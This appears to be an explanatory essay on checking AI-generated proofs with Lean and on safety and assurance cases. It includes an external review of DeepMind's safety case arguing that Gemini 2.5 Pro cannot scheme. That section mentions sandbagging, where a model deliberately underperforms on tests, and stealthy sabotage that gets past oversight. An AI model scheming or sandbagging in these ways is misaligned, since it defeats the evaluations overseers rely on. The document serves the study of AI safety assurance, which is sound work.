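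On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results, each with a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model generated the mathematical arguments, while the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness.

Sienicki and Sienicki's audit, published on 10 September, covers 18 reviews of individual chapters, with one to three reviews for each of the ten results. They conclude that no confirmed substantive error in any of the principal results remains in these reviews. They also say that 18 reviews don't mean 18 independent reviewers, and that nobody reconstructed all ten proofs. For instance, a reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated an important constant, about 0.6044, but didn't rederive every estimate. The auditors aren't independent either, because they organized the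 review project and wrote some of the reviews, as they acknowledge in a statement of conflicts of interest.

Their audit sorts findings into four categories, which are more informative than "correct" and "incorrect":

| Finding | Meaning | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed mathematical error | a false statement, an invalid step, a violated condition or a reproducible counterexample | none still standing in a principal result |
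| Unresolved proof gap | a necessary step without enough justification for others to check it | possibly some steps in Chapter 8 |
| Expository omission | a missing derivation that a reader can restore without changing the claim | a calculation in Chapter 10 that the text calls "direct" |
| Verification incomplete | the reviewer didn't check deeply enough to judge either way | Chapter 8 as a whole |

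The gap on page four of the engineer's derivation would be an unresolved gap in the proof rather than a step left out of the explanation, because filling it requires a new premise, which changes the claim.

An early review of Chapter 6 seemed to have found a confirmed error. The chapter is about games that players play in many rounds at once, and its argument uses the condition

(1 / (n − |D|)) · Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

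where the sum runs over the rounds i outside a set D. The bar over the W means "not", so the condition says that the average probability of *failing* a remaining round is greater than δ. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The reviewer therefore read a condition about the probability of succeeding, and objected that the argument had it the wrong way round. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and could even support a counterexample to it. The auditors withdrew it after they looked at the typeset page.

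So a reason for doubt can be mistaken. Until someone compared the formula with the original, readers of the review seemed to have a good undermining defeater. Anyone who challenges a derivation should check that they are reading what its author wrote, especially if the objection depends on a single sign.

Chapter 8 concerns a conjecture about the volume of certain convex shapes. One of its two reviewers asked for minor revisions. The other had no counterexample but asked for major revisions, because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check completely. A later paper by another mathematician settles the related question of which shapes reach the maximum volume, but it doesn't verify the disputed steps.

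The audit's most serious reservation is about Chapter 8, but how serious it is depends on the Lean proof. OpenAI's records show no uses of "sorry" in the principal formal results for any of the ten chapters. If the formal statement for Chapter 8 matches the published theorem, and the proof uses no extra axioms, the theorem is established even if the manuscript's argument has a gap. The gap would still matter to mathematicians who want to understand the result or reuse its methods. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true would learn more from comparing the formal and published statements than from rereading the manuscript.

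Later research supports some of the other results. Chapter 7 shows that a problem about lattices is hard to solve even approximately, to within a factor of n^(1/400), and another researcher has since claimed the same for the much larger factor n^(1/8 − ε). If the definitions and assumptions match, the stronger result implies OpenAI's. Chapter 4 refutes a conjecture of Alain Connes with an infinite family of counterexamples. An independent paper, written with help from an OpenAI model, gives a single counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture but doesn't confirm that OpenAI's infinite family exists.

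OpenAI's description of the achievement held up less well than the theorems. It had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The reviewers of Chapter 5 thought its mathematics was very probably correct but also wanted clearer credit for existing methods. A kernel can't check whether a proof properly credits earlier work.

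### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

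OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. The company also revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. The three withdrawals amount to an error rate of 0.4% across the 722 manuscripts, but that figure reflects only the errors people had found after one day. The errors also weren't independent, since one wrong sign led to all three withdrawals.

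Most of the collection has no machine-checked proof. The latest account, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), puts the share of principal results with a Lean proof at about 42%. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some of the unformalized results may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. The share with Lean proofs also varies by field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven that seemed relevant to him. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof.

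It therefore makes little sense to trust or distrust the 722 manuscripts as a group. For a manuscript with a Lean proof, the reader's main job is to check the formal statement, its definitions and its axioms. If there is no Lean proof, the reader needs to check the steps, as the First Proof referees had to. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, which would have made this difference clear from the start.

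### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that it doesn't, along with a Lean version. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, and formalization took another 17 hours. At that point, nobody had independently verified the result, and the Clay Institute hadn't accepted it. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

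Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans". Mathematicians had made a similar complaint about Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four color theorem.

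The statement needs as much attention as the proof, because small changes can make the problem easy. The official problem requires the fluid's total energy to stay finite. Without this condition, a simple flow is enough. The fluid squeezes together in one direction and stretches out in another, at a speed equal to the distance from the center divided by the time left before noon. With a suitable pressure, this flow satisfies the equations, and its speed becomes infinite at noon. But the fluid far from the center is already moving arbitrarily fast, so its energy is infinite from the beginning. A Lean file that left out the energy condition could contain a correct proof of this trivial fact under the name of the famous problem. OpenAI describes a flow whose energy stays finite, so there is no sign that it made this mistake. A reader can confirm that the condition is included only by reading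 the formal statement, which is much shorter than 166 pages.

### What this does to the dispute about proof

The proof requirement seemed hard to use because the engineer was reading the derivation to find out whether it was a proof. A successful check largely removes this difficulty for the encoded statement. She can learn that every step is valid without being able to follow any of them, and she can repeat the check herself. For a decision about backups, it hardly matters that she is relying on a very dependable machine, though a strict defender of the requirement might object that she doesn't grasp the proof.

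But no kernel can check that "Approved" means what she means by it, because her meaning isn't written in Lean. She has to read the definition and judge whether it seems right. So the dispute about appearances now applies to a few lines of definitions and premises. Huemer would say she may accept the definition unless she has a reason to doubt it. De Toffoli would ask whether it meets the standards of people who are good at writing such definitions. Those experts would probably ask what happens to an agent with no supervisor.

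Having three lines to judge instead of six pages is still a great improvement. The engineer can also use Lean to test the definition by trying to prove something that should follow from it. "If a deletion is approved, some person approved it" should be trivial to prove, but she couldn't prove it under the first definition. FaithformBench tests translators, not readers, so it doesn't measure the separate rate at which people overlook wrong definitions.

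### Which safety claims a formal proof can cover

A safety claim can go into Lean if someone can describe the system exactly and define every term in the claim. Many claims satisfy this only in part:

| Claim | What a formal proof could cover | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No agent can delete a backup without a recorded approval | the permission rules as written | whether the servers enforce those rules |
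| A program never writes outside its own memory | the code, given a model of the processor | whether the real processor behaves like the model |
| A small neural network's output stays below a limit for all inputs in a given range | the network's calculations | whether real inputs stay in that range |
| Fewer than one request in 1,000 gets a dangerous answer | the statistics, given a sample | whether the sample resembles real use, and whether graders recognize dangerous answers |
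| An AI system has no hidden goals | very little, without an agreed formal definition of a hidden goal | nearly everything |

In the first four rows, the open questions are mostly about whether a formal description fits the world. Sienicki and Sienicki expect the same difficulty in physics, chemistry and biology, where they think formal deduction usually can't settle whether a claim is scientifically valid. People have to answer such questions by testing and observation.

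The last row is different because nobody knows how to state its claim formally. People usually prove something narrower instead, such as that the system can't send data to an outside address. This can be well worth proving, but someone then has to argue, outside Lean, that the narrower claim is enough. "Approval" is also hard to define, though less so. Even the corrected definition counts a deletion as approved if a supervisor clicked "yes" without reading the request.

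## How safety analysis treats arguments and doubts

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power, rail and defense often have to argue for safety claims that nobody can prove formally, and they set out these arguments in safety cases. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that it is safe to give agents access to the backups. Narrower claims together support the main claim, and still narrower ones support those, down to claims that rest directly on evidence such as test results. An assurance case has the same structure but can also cover other properties, such as security or reliability.

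Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The organization that builds the system writes the case and reviews it first, and then a certification authority decides whether to accept it. In a widely used procedure by the safety researcher Tim Kelly, reviewers first work out what the argument is, then check that it follows the rules of its notation and is complete enough to assess, and finally look for reasons why it might fail. Kelly warns that finding the argument in a long document can take so much work that reviewers comment mainly on its presentation. They may then report no serious doubts because they never reached the step of looking for any.

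Yu and colleagues also had four AI models review assurance cases. The models found some real problems, but they sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to be useful, so the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. The newest of the four models came out in early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

### Assurance 2.0

In many safety cases, the narrower claims strongly suggest the broader one but don't guarantee it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter method in which every step should eventually be deductive. The whole argument then approximates a valid proof, but its conclusion is only plausible because its premises are only plausible.

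Insisting on deduction helps people see what an argument leaves out. Suppose the engineer's safety case shows that none of the 340 agents on a list can delete a backup without approval, and concludes that no agent can. This follows only if the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby would have her add that as a "side claim" and find evidence for it. The step on page four also needs a side claim, that every agent has a supervisor. One of their examples is an expression like x/y, which makes sense only if y isn't zero. A side claim saying so would have stopped the "proof" that 1 = 2. Someone who can't yet say what a step is missing can add an unsupported claim that *something* is missing, so that nobody forgets about it.

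The proof requirement also demands that every step follow, but Assurance 2.0 needs a way to assess premises too. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true with how likely it would be if *c* were false. One measure they describe is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

One way to score how strongly evidence supports a claim is to take the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, subtract the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, and divide by the sum of the two. The score is 0 if the evidence is equally likely either way, and 1 if it could appear only when the claim is true. For example, if reviewers pass 95% of valid derivations and 40% of flawed ones, a pass scores (0.95 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or about 0.41.

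Bloomfield and Rushby apply the idea to a test oracle, which decides whether a system has passed a test. In their example, engineers validated the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of the system, but some requirements have since changed. The old results would look the same whether or not the oracle can judge the new requirements, so they score zero. In most cases they don't recommend calculating such scores, because they think asking the question informally already brings significant benefits.

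### Looking for doubts

Under default acceptance, the engineer needs only to have no defeater. Assurance 2.0 sets a stricter standard, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the Indefeasibility Criterion. A belief is justified only if people have dealt with every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. To meet this standard, whoever writes a safety case has to search thoroughly for defeaters and record how each one was answered. So if the engineer has no doubts because she never looked for any, she doesn't yet have a justified belief, even if the derivation is flawless.

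The main reason for this rule is confirmation bias. People write a safety case to show that a system is safe, so they tend to notice whatever supports that conclusion. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a countercase, an argument that the system is *not* safe, perhaps written by a separate team. The engineer could ask a colleague to spend an hour trying to show that some agent could delete a backup without approval. One such agent would be enough, and an agent with no supervisor is an obvious one to try.

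Huemer would say the engineer's belief can be justified before anyone does this search. But he accepts that a belief with very serious consequences may call for more investigation, so he could still advise her to search before she signs.

There is some evidence that searching for doubts works. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. One belonged to an organization that had written a safety case for every release of its product. The first time the organization deliberately tried to defeat its own argument, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. This is one person's account, and the researchers recruited people from their own professional networks. But it shows how a team can write several safety cases and see nothing wrong with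 them despite many problems.

### Counting the doubts

Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by finding reasons to doubt it and eliminating them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains that these reasons, called defeaters, can be reasons to think that the claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the conclusion might not follow from the premises. Philosophers usually group the last two together as undermining defeaters. John Goodenough and his colleagues proposed measuring confidence by the number of doubts resolved. If eight of a case's ten defeaters have been resolved, its "Baconian probability", named after Francis Bacon, is 8 out of 10. This doesn't mean that the claim is 80% likely to be true.

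One problem is that the count depends on how people divide up their doubts. The engineer could list one defeater, "some agent may have no supervisor", or 340 defeaters, one for each agent. If she finds supervisors for all but one agent, she has resolved either 0 out of 1 defeaters or 339 out of 340, although the facts are the same and the remaining agent might be able to delete every backup.

Diemert and colleagues heard a related complaint from practitioners, that authors can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater. A case can then collect many resolved defeaters that artificially increase confidence in it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor records also let people game an audit. They propose a standard card for each defeater, recording who raised it, why it matters, where it applies and what risk remains after it is resolved. This should make trivial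 defeaters easier to spot, but so far they have tried it in only two case studies.

People also disagree about whether resolving a doubt should increase confidence. On one view, it only restores the confidence the argument deserved before anyone raised the doubt. On another, the authors deserve some credit for finding and answering it. Each view seems right about some people. If the engineer thought there was a 10% chance that some agent had no supervisor, she should become more confident when she learns that they all have one. If the possibility had never occurred to her, she was already as confident as if she had checked, so the check only gives her a better reason for that confidence.

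### Seven claims at 99.3%

A count can't show how likely a claim is to be true, so some researchers assign probabilities instead. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The argument's two main branches are that the system wouldn't give attackers significant help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

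Barrett and colleagues studied a small part of this case, with seven components that all had to hold. Small doubts about the components add up, as they do over the steps of a long derivation. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, people would need to be 99.3% confident in each component. This figure is the same whether they multiply the seven confidences, which assumes that the components are independent, or add the seven doubts, which doesn't. With 100 components, they would need to be about 99.95% confident in each.

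Barrett and colleagues think even 99.3% would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future. They suggest that having several different arguments for the same claim might help, as separate derivations do when their mistakes are independent.

Barrett and colleagues estimated their probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them over several rounds, but they used AI models in place of the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't make them accurate, because models trained on similar data may produce the same wrong figure.

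Earlier methods for calculating confidence have a poor record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 of them and got implausible results from every one by slightly changing its inventors' own examples. Of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of such methods, and some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". However, only two of the 19 had used one on a real system, and neither was among the 13. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to produce but thought that trying could improve a safety case.

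### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming. Slightly simplified, the argument was:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances.
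2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming.

This argument is valid, so the important questions are what its terms mean and whether its premises are true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six examined these questions, working about one day a week for three months. The reviewers read the case separately, checked each step of its argument for defeaters, made their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, and wrote three countercases.

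Some of the reviewers' objections were about the meaning of terms. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included any single incident that costs more than $1 billion. The case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers challenged the first premise with two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million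 orders to the market in 45 minutes.

The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a clear example. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas a saboteur has to get a harmful change past other people on purpose. But if an honest mistake can get through ordinary checks, sabotage that looks like one might too, without exceptional stealth. The examples show that the first premise needs better support than DeepMind gave it, though they don't refute it. The reviewers had expected threat modeling and worked examples, and found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems to human employees.

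The second premise rested on tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers thought these were moderately good evidence that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities it would need in real use. They also pointed out that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself but said the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind hadn't estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

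Most of these objections are undermining defeaters, which weaken DeepMind's reasons for thinking the model was safe but don't show that it was dangerous. DeepMind had little opportunity to answer them, since it only clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision, which may have been unfair if it was only research. Robin Bloomfield co-wrote the review and helped invent Assurance 2.0, so it wasn't an independent test of the method. But the review found specific weaknesses that someone checking only whether the conclusion followed would have missed.

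### When an AI system writes the first draft

The reviewers recommend that outsiders form their own view of the risks before they look at the developer's, so that the developer's view doesn't influence them. Siddique (2026) similarly argues in *The Competence Shadow* that when safety engineers start from an AI system's analysis, it affects which problems they think of, so they are less likely to notice what the AI missed.

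Siddique's model estimates what share of a system's real safety problems people will find. Suppose that an engineer working alone finds 85% of them and an AI system finds 65%. If the AI goes first and the engineer then reviews its work, the share they find is

AI share + (1 − AI share) × *s* × engineer's share,

where *s* is how much of her usual ability she still applies to the problems the AI missed. Siddique multiplies four effects to get *s*. The draft narrows what she considers (0.8), she spends 70% of her effort checking what is already there (0.3), she drops some of her own findings because the AI didn't make them (0.7), and her managers cut the available time by 40% (0.6). This makes *s* about 0.10, and the result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68%. So she and the AI together find fewer problems than she would have found alone.

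| Who does what | Share of problems found in Siddique's examples |
|---|---|
| One engineer works alone | 85% |
| The AI writes a draft and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their findings | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis and the AI helps only with tasks such as formatting | 84% |
| An engineer writes the analysis and the AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

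These results are theoretical, and Siddique chose the inputs as plausible illustrations and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 90% figure assumes that the engineer has all the time she needs. If her managers cut her time by 40% here too, it falls to about 67%, which is no better than letting the AI go first. The formula for separate work also gives an impossible result when there is one engineer instead of three. It gives 84%, less than the 85% she finds alone, although the combined list includes everything she found. Siddique also says that letting the AI go first does no harm once the AI can find 74% of the problems, but the paper's formula puts that threshold at about 84%.

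So the percentages are weak evidence, but the basic idea is plausible. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants weren't safety engineers, and the experiment didn't test the order of work. Still, it would take the engineer very little effort to list, before opening the derivation, every way she can think of for an agent to delete a backup.

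### Judgments that trial and error can't correct

Safety engineers' oversights would matter less if they could learn from their mistakes without much harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on the safety of advanced AI often doesn't allow this. Much of it consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear standards of success and which people tend to misjudge.

A task can be fuzzy and still be easy to judge. People rarely misjudge whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what counts as one. It is much harder to decide how much an experiment on a small, safe model shows about a larger one. Researchers can't give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or signals inside the model. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the system's behavior in untested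 situations.

Other sciences have survived many errors of judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea, and being wrong about it for decades hurt nobody. But if researchers are too optimistic about a powerful AI system, they may discover their mistake only after someone has deployed the system and it has done serious damage. Even a careful review may not find the mistake in time if training has made the system's errors harder for reviewers to see, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

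This argument is about systems much more capable than today's, and Bowkis and colleagues say that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch. The argument also doesn't apply to every safety question. For example, the engineer could copy a few worthless files to a test server and let the agents try to delete them.

### Ten findings that share an assumption

Even if all the evidence is sound, people can combine it badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving some evidence that an AI system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, together they may provide much less support than they seem to.

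The difference can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a study always gives a favorable result if the system is safe, and does so half the time if it isn't. Each favorable result then favors safety by 2 to 1, and ten independent favorable results together favor it by 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten rest on one framework, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the results would have looked favorable anyway, whether or not the system was safe. Then:

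- P(ten favorable results, if the system is safe) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1
- P(ten favorable results, if it is unsafe) = 0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201

The ten results now favor safety by only 1 to 0.201, or about 5 to 1. For someone who started with even odds, the probability that the system is safe is about 83%, not 99.9%.

Another hundred studies of the same kind would still leave the odds at 5 to 1, because the remaining doubt is about the framework. One more 2-to-1 result that didn't depend on the framework would raise them to about 10 to 1. Testing the framework itself could help even more. If tests reduced the chance that it is wrong from 20% to 2%, the original ten results would favor safety by about 48 to 1.

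Five to one is also the best case. Suppose that, when the framework is right, each study gives a favorable result 80% of the time if the system is safe and 40% of the time if it isn't. If the framework were certain to be right, each favorable result would favor safety by 2 to 1. But with the same 20% doubt about the framework, ten favorable results out of ten would favor safety by only about 1.4 to 1, because getting no unfavorable results would be a sign that the framework is wrong.

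People often don't know what their pieces of evidence have in common. AI systems that share training data may make the same mistakes, and human reviewers may have the same biases. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another, might help, but people can only draw the dependences they have noticed. An AI system could instead pick out a few key studies for people to examine closely, though they would have to trust its choice.

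### Deciding with doubts left over

Requiring indefeasibility could block every decision, because someone can always think of another doubt. The practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed said they had no clear rule for when to stop looking for doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby want to avoid blocking every decision, and they warn that excessive caution can lead people to reject good systems.

Their criterion is less strict than its name suggests, because it allows doubts to remain if people have examined them and consciously decided what to do about them. The engineer could answer the worry about agents without supervisors by checking that every agent has a supervisor. Or she could have the servers refuse every deletion request from an agent without one, which might be quicker than repairing the argument. She can't rule out that a supervisor will someday click "yes" without reading the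 request. But if the company also keeps a copy of the backups that no agent can reach, she could record this as a residual doubt and explain why the risk is acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby also say that a case stops being indefeasible if there may be doubts that people don't know about. Nobody could meet this condition literally. It is more useful to ask whether the search for doubts was thorough enough for the decision at stake. Standards in some industries require more evidence for more critical systems, but Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI had no such standard, so developers had to decide for themselves how much evidence was enough.

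Residual doubts can also add up, just as small risks of error do in a long derivation. Someone who accepts thirty doubts one at a time, each for a good reason, could easily miss their combined effect.

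## When a reviewer should accept, check or challenge an AI derivation

Nobody can remove every doubt about a derivation, so a reviewer has to decide how sure she needs to be. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. He compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We want much stronger evidence for the first, because a mistake could kill people. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, Rudner concluded that scientists can't accept one without making a value judgment.

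Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should say how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be good enough for giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

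Jeffrey's advice is useful to a reviewer even if Rudner is right. One team might rely on the engineer's derivation for a test server full of worthless files, and another might later rely on it for the real backups. The second team can't tell what standard she applied if she writes only "approved", but they can apply their own standard if she writes "one reader, no errors found, about 95% likely to be valid".

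But people also risk error in the choices they make before anyone states a probability. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* gives examples from animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. The researchers have to choose a level of statistical significance, and a stricter level makes them less likely to blame a harmless chemical but more likely to miss a harmful one. They can reduce both risks only with a better experiment. They face similar choices when they classify data and interpret results. So when an AI system reports a probability, a reviewer may need to ask about the choices behind it, such as whether the system counted borderline results as failures.

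Douglas also limits how values may influence a judgment. The harm a mistake would do is a reason to demand more evidence, but it isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis. Losing the backups would be terrible, but that doesn't make the derivation less likely to be valid.

### Whether stakes change what she may believe

Some philosophers think that stakes also affect what a person knows or is justified in believing, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Gao's *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment* describes the standard example. Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. She seems to know that it will be open this Saturday if it hardly matters whether she deals with her cheque before Monday, but not if it matters a great deal, even though her memory is the same.

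Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath support the view by arguing that three plausible claims conflict:

1. Whether someone knows something depends on factors such as her evidence and reliability, and not on the stakes.
2. She can know it even if there is a small chance that she is wrong.
3. If she knows it, she may rely on it when deciding what to do.

If the stakes are high enough, the small chance of error makes it unreasonable to rely on the claim. Claim 3 then implies that she no longer knows it, although only the stakes have changed. Fantl and McGrath give up claim 1. Fantl and McGrath (2009) also connect the issue to Rudner's argument about accepting hypotheses.

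An evidentialist, who thinks that only evidence bears on what we should believe, can reject claim 3 instead. In an example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026), a host knows which of two sandwiches is nut-free and then learns that a guest has a peanut allergy. The evidentialist says that the host still knows which sandwich is nut-free but should now act differently.

This seems the simpler description of the engineer's situation. If she finds out that the servers hold the only copy of the payroll records, she learns nothing new about the permission rules. Either way, both sides would tell her not to sign yet.

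The two sides can disagree more when a person doesn't know the stakes. According to Gao, Jason Stanley thinks high stakes can take away someone's knowledge even if she is unaware of them, while many philosophers deny that facts she has no access to could affect her justification. Whoever is right, the engineer should ask what depends on the backups before deciding how carefully to check.

She should also ask what other arguments will use her conclusion. Fantl and McGrath argue in *Pragmatic encroachment* that stakes affect whether a claim is supported well enough to be a reason for believing other things. If they are right, a conclusion good enough for a minor decision may not be good enough as a premise in a safety case.

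### A rule for further checks

Suppose a derivation has passed one review, and someone proposes a further check. The check is worth making if

p × d × L > cost of the check + expected cost of a false alarm,

where p is the chance that an argument which passed the first review is flawed, d is the share of such flaws the new check would catch, and L is how much worse it is to act on a flawed argument than to catch the flaw first.

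Let p be 0.05, which is about what Bayes' rule gives when 80% of an author's arguments are valid and the review misses 20% of flawed ones. Suppose the new check costs $20,000 and catches half of the remaining flaws. It also objects to 10% of valid arguments, and each false objection costs $30,000 in delay and extra work. The expected cost of false objections is then 0.95 × 0.1 × $30,000, or $2,850.

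| Loss from acting on a flawed argument | Expected saving (p × d × L) | Total expected cost | Check further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2,500 | $22,850 | no |
| $10 million | $250,000 | $22,850 | yes |

The break-even loss is about $914,000. L should be an average, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. If only one flawed derivation in five would lead to a $10 million loss, L is $2 million, and the check is still worth making.

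A narrower check can be worth making when the stakes are much lower. Checking the list of supervisors might cost $50 of the engineer's time. If there is a 1% chance that some agent has no supervisor, and the list would certainly show it, the check saves an expected $1,000 even when L is only $100,000.

The rule assumes that the result could change what she does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that rely on stored memories, proves that a check is worthless if she would go ahead even after a bad result, or refuse even after a good one. Suppose that refusing to give the agents access would cost the company $200,000, and a mistake would cost $10 million. If the check never objects to valid arguments, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 2.6%, which still leaves an expected loss of $256,000, more than the cost of refusing. She should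 refuse either way, so the $20,000 would be wasted. A check that caught 90% of the flaws would lower the expected loss after a clean result to about $52,000, so she could go ahead.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice between accepting an answer, rejecting it, and sending it for an expensive check that the paper treats as reliable. If a cheap check gives accurate probabilities that answers are right, the best policy has two thresholds. As a simplified example, suppose the expensive check costs $20,000, wrongly accepting an argument costs $1 million, and wrongly rejecting one costs $100,000. The reviewer should then accept arguments that are more than 98% likely to be right, reject those below 20%, and send the rest for the expensive check. This includes a derivation with a 95% chance of being valid.

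When Kiyani and colleagues don't assume the probabilities are accurate, they adjust the thresholds as results come in. Their method also sends a small random share of the clear cases for the thorough check. Random rechecks are a good habit for human reviewers too, because a reviewer who never rechecks the arguments she accepts can't find out that her quick check has stopped working.

### Harm that nobody can undo

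The rule works best for losses that a company could survive many times. It is much less helpful if a mistake, such as deploying a dangerous AI system, would do permanent damage. If L is $10 billion and p is already 0.05%, another check that catches half of the remaining flaws is worth up to $2.5 million. The rule therefore justifies check after check, but it gives no threshold at which the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. It also relies on averaging over many decisions, which is little help if one bad outcome would prevent any later ones.

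One alternative is the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey considers it too cautious as a general policy. He thinks some situations do call for the greatest caution, but that nobody has explained which ones. Situations that risk irreversible harm are natural candidates, but even there the rule could forbid almost any action, since every argument might be flawed.

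A ceiling on p is less extreme. A company could, for example, bar people from acting on a derivation unless the chance that it is flawed is below 0.1%. The ceiling should depend on how many such decisions people make. If fifty derivations each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is almost 5%.

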